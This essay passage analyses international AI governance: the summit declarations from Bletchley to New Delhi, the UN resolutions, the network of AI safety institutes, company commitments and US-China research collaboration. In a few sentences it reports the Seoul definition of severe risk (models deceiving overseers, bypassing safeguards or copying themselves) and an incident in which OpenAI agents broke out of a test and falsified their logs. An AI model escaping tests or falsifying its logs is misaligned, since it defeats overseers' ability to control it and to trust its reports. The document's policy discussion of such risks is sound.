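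The experience with biological weapons is an argument against promises that nobody can check, since the Soviet programme might have been harder to hide if the convention had included inspections. This argument is weaker against the current US–China talks, which do not require either side to give anything up. Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, less than two months after it announced the incident channel with Beijing, so the talks have evidently not led it to relax them. Chris McGuire doubts that the relationship allows much more than dialogue, but he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

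Rivals can also test a verification method before either makes a promise that depends on it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. Bucknall and colleagues credit this experiment with helping later arms control. The United States and China could run a similar test in a data centre that holds nothing secret. Each would let the other's engineers install their devices, then try to fool those devices.

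## What the international AI declarations have changed

Like most promises about AI, the declarations on civil AI that governments have signed since 2023 include no means of checking compliance, so their effect can be judged only by what governments and companies did next. The main declarations come from four summits. The United States and China both signed at the first and last, but each signed at only one of the two in between.

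| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Identify and understand the risks of the most capable models, and act on them "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Link national safety institutes; work out when a model's risks become severe |
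| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Widen access to AI; keep discussing its governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Take note of voluntary schemes for sharing AI and its benefits |

### From catastrophe to impact

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's opportunities but devotes more text to its dangers. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intentional or not, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, with each government free to decide what was appropriate.

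The next day, a smaller group recognised the importance of working together on testing models, according to the UK government statement *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and did not include China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. So the division between a broad declaration that includes China and practical work that does not dates from the first summit.

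*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, contains the most specific language of the series. The leaders promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase China would have been very unlikely to sign. The ministers left it out of their statement, but China is not on their list of countries either. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

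That deadline passed, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". They gave far more space to access, jobs, energy use and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies.

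Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The United States seems to have had the opposite objection, since Vance warned at the summit against regulating AI too much.

The New Delhi declaration no longer uses the words "risk", "safety" or "harm" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It has sections on sharing AI resources, economic growth, security, science, social access, skills and energy efficiency. It replaces the earlier texts' call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with "secure, trustworthy and robust". The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

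The names of the summits changed in the same direction, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit to AI Impact Summit. Part of the reason is that the participants changed. Britain invited 28 countries, many of them rich, while India was the first host from the Global South and brought in dozens of governments whose main worry is that they will have no useful AI. That worry is as legitimate as the fear of a catastrophe, but the New Delhi signatories could have addressed both by keeping a paragraph on severe risks.

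### Why ninety countries signed in New Delhi

Countries and organisations kept joining the New Delhi Declaration after the summit. The total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 by the 24th, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries, including Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States.

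The figure is hard to compare with Bletchley's 28, because governments not invited in 2023 could not have signed. The behaviour of governments that could sign every time is better evidence. The Trump administration refused the Paris text and signed the Indian one a year later. In between, it had become more hostile to international governance of AI, which Michael Kratsios rejected again at the New Delhi summit. Two weeks before that summit, Washington and Beijing had both declined to endorse the REAIM document on military AI. Neither government had become more willing to sign declarations in general, so the most likely explanation is that the Indian one committed its signatories to less.

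The United States had other reasons to please its host. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, on the sidelines of the summit, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a thaw in relations after friction over Russian oil. But it is easier for a government to be polite to its host when the text commits it to nothing.

The text was also nearly finished before the five days of meetings began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these discussions were reflected in the official outcome.

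The signatures reflect some agreement. Most governments want cheaper access to AI, better training for their workers and systems that use less energy, and they were not arguing about those goals before the summit. They disagree about who may buy the best chips and who should oversee the best models, but the text addresses neither question. Nolan points out that the signatories called for fair access without mentioning how much of the world's computing power the United States and China control.

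MeriTalk interprets the American signature as part of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, which is a fair description of the summits' direction. But the ninety governments did not reject binding rules, because nobody offered them any.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China each led a resolution on civil AI through the General Assembly in 2024. Neither is binding, and both exclude military uses.

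The American resolution came first, on 21 March. In *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly encourages states to test AI systems for risks before use and to let outsiders report faults and incidents. It also calls on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Much of the rest concerns help for developing countries, including funding, training and internet connections.

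American diplomats worked hard to win this broad support. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that they took comments from 120 countries and that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December. Developing countries added wording on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband. China was not among the 55 sponsors of the 11 March draft but had joined them by the time the Assembly adopted the text ten days later.

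China's resolution followed on 1 July. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly asks richer countries to share knowledge, train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It calls for a central UN role in development cooperation and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It also asks the secretary-general to report on the difficulties that developing countries face, but "within existing resources", so the report required no new funding.

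The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, and a spokesperson for its UN mission said the text fitted the vision Washington had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the Chinese and American resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role".

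On the same day, Fu attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Treasury still issued the final rule that October. The term "non-discriminatory" was open to more than one reading. American officials presumably took it as a general aspiration, or as something that security measures override, while Fu took it as a criticism of what Washington was doing.

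The American text has a similar weakness. It does not identify which AI systems breach human rights law or make anyone responsible for deciding, so China could co-sponsor it without changing how its police use facial recognition. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic", and the same is true of the American one.

A change of government affected American policy more than either vote did. Introducing the March resolution, the US representative said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Eighteen months later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI, although the resolution had not changed. In the meantime, the Assembly went further, setting up its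 scientific panel and Global Dialogue in 2025.

### What came after the summits

The clearest institutional result is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Leaders agreed in Seoul to create it. According to the UK government, members were to share information about models and their limits, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* lists joint research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI first among its priorities.

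The members have tested models together. In their first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led trials of an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Small differences in how the teams ran a test changed the results, so the same model could pass in Tokyo and fail in London. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, before the companies released them.

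In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By July 2026 they had met again in Seoul and published guidance on good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The United States remained a member, and *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from its standards agency, NIST, lists methods for automated testing that members agree on.

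The new name probably helped to keep the Americans there. NIST made a similar change at home in 2026, when it dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of a consortium that had begun with more than 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the consortium's new aims, including promoting the use of American-made AI. The consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security, so some of the old work continues.

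The network has done less about incidents, which the Seoul leaders had wanted it to monitor. When the United States and China decided in 2026 that they needed to warn each other of accidents, they set up a separate channel because China does not belong to the network.

At Bletchley, Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 governments, including the United States and China, named experts to its advisory panel. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers noted it in their statement. The full report appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The text that ministers signed in New Delhi nevertheless mentioned none of the risks the report describes.

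Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would measure severe risks and at what point they would refuse to develop or release a model. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published such policies in February 2025, but several other signatories missed the deadline.

In New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, which could help governments follow the effects on jobs. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in neglected languages and cultures, though Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* notes that this promise leaves them "flexibility" over their tools and methods. Both promises could be useful to a hospital in Bihar, but neither concerns the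 severe risks on the Seoul list.

### What would have happened anyway

Some of these results would probably not exist without the summits. No government was planning an international scientific report before Britain needed an outcome for the Bletchley summit. The network grew directly out of the Seoul text, although Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together and might have brought in other countries later. The company policies published in February 2025 are the best evidence that the summits affected conduct, because they came out at about the same time, just before a deadline that the signatories had accepted in Seoul.

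The summits deserve less credit for the first institutes. Britain had set up an AI taskforce months before Bletchley and turned it into an institute in time for the event. The American institute followed from an order that President Biden signed two days before the summit opened. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023. The EU's AI Act, which does bind developers, was proposed in 2021. In these cases governments and companies used the summits to announce things they were already doing, though a public deadline may have sped them up.

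Germany's government signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Seoul but did not decide to create an AI security institute until June 2026. According to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, the issue drew wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Mythos against the country's financial system. Fear of this one model seems to have led to the decision within a few months, after two years in which signing the declarations had not. The declarations may still affect what Germany builds, since the new institute is to work on common standards with foreign partners, and a network of such partners now exists. But Wählisch says the government has yet to settle the institute's mandate and what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk.

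India's record is weaker still. It signed the declarations at Bletchley and in Seoul, announced an institute in January 2025 and then hosted a summit, but in May 2026 it was still advertising for the institute's director. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, says that no Indian body exists solely to test the models that companies release to Indian users.

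In most of these cases, declarations helped governments that already wanted to act do so together and in compatible ways, but they rarely led other governments to act.

### Papers that Americans and Chinese write together

Scientists cooperate whether or not their governments sign anything, and joint papers are a rough measure of this cooperation. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2023 counted the AI papers with at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution. The yearly number had grown about fourfold since 2010 and was about two and a half times the number for the next pair, Britain and China. But it grew by only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rate in the series.

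More recent figures cover only NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The magazine Wired searched its accepted papers for those with authors from institutions in both countries, and found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, too small a change over two years to call a trend.

Both counts go by where authors work. They leave out the many Chinese scientists at American universities who write with American colleagues, and they may count a single researcher with posts in both countries as a collaboration. Many papers at a conference like NeurIPS are about making AI more capable, so they are not evidence of cooperation on safety. However, American and Chinese safety researchers do often write together.

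Joint work has therefore levelled off but not collapsed while Washington tightened its chip controls and turned against international governance. There is no sign that any summit increased it. Visa rules, research-security checks and cautious university lawyers probably matter more than the wording of a communiqué to an American scientist choosing a co-author.

### The case for declarations

Defenders of declarations can point first to shared terms, as they can with military AI. China's resolution repeats the American formula "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the Seoul ministers stated that a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission poses a severe risk. Two years later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and falsified their logs. A government that wants to complain about such an incident can cite a description that 27 countries and the EU have already accepted.

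They can also point to the regular meetings. The network of institutes survived a change of American government that ended US support for most international work on AI. Its technical staff know one another, have run the same tests and have argued about why their results differed. If governments ever want binding rules on testing, these people would have to write them. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign that New Delhi had produced any company commitments, and hoped they would begin a process that leads to binding agreements.

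The argument that the declarations have changed something is stronger for the institutes than for the vocabulary, because words can be dropped, as "safe" had been by the New Delhi summit. The Seoul definition of severe risk is useful to diplomats only while people remember it.

### Signatures that cost nothing

Critics reply that a government can sign such texts without giving anything up and may then feel it has acted. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* complains that governments have become very good at producing principles while guidance outpaces implementation, and asks who is responsible for putting any of it into practice. The missing thresholds illustrate the complaint, since no government had to explain why they never appeared.

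Signing a declaration can have consequences for a government, however, as the refusals of the United States and Britain in Paris show. Governments hesitate to sign a text that others could use against them, as they did with the REAIM document, so more can be learned from their refusals than from their signatures. A host who wants many endorsers has a reason to remove anything that might cause a refusal.

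In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They argue that voluntary promises by companies are not enough. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. A register is a smaller demand than a limit on training, but it would be harder to sign than a declaration because governments would have to report their own companies' accidents.
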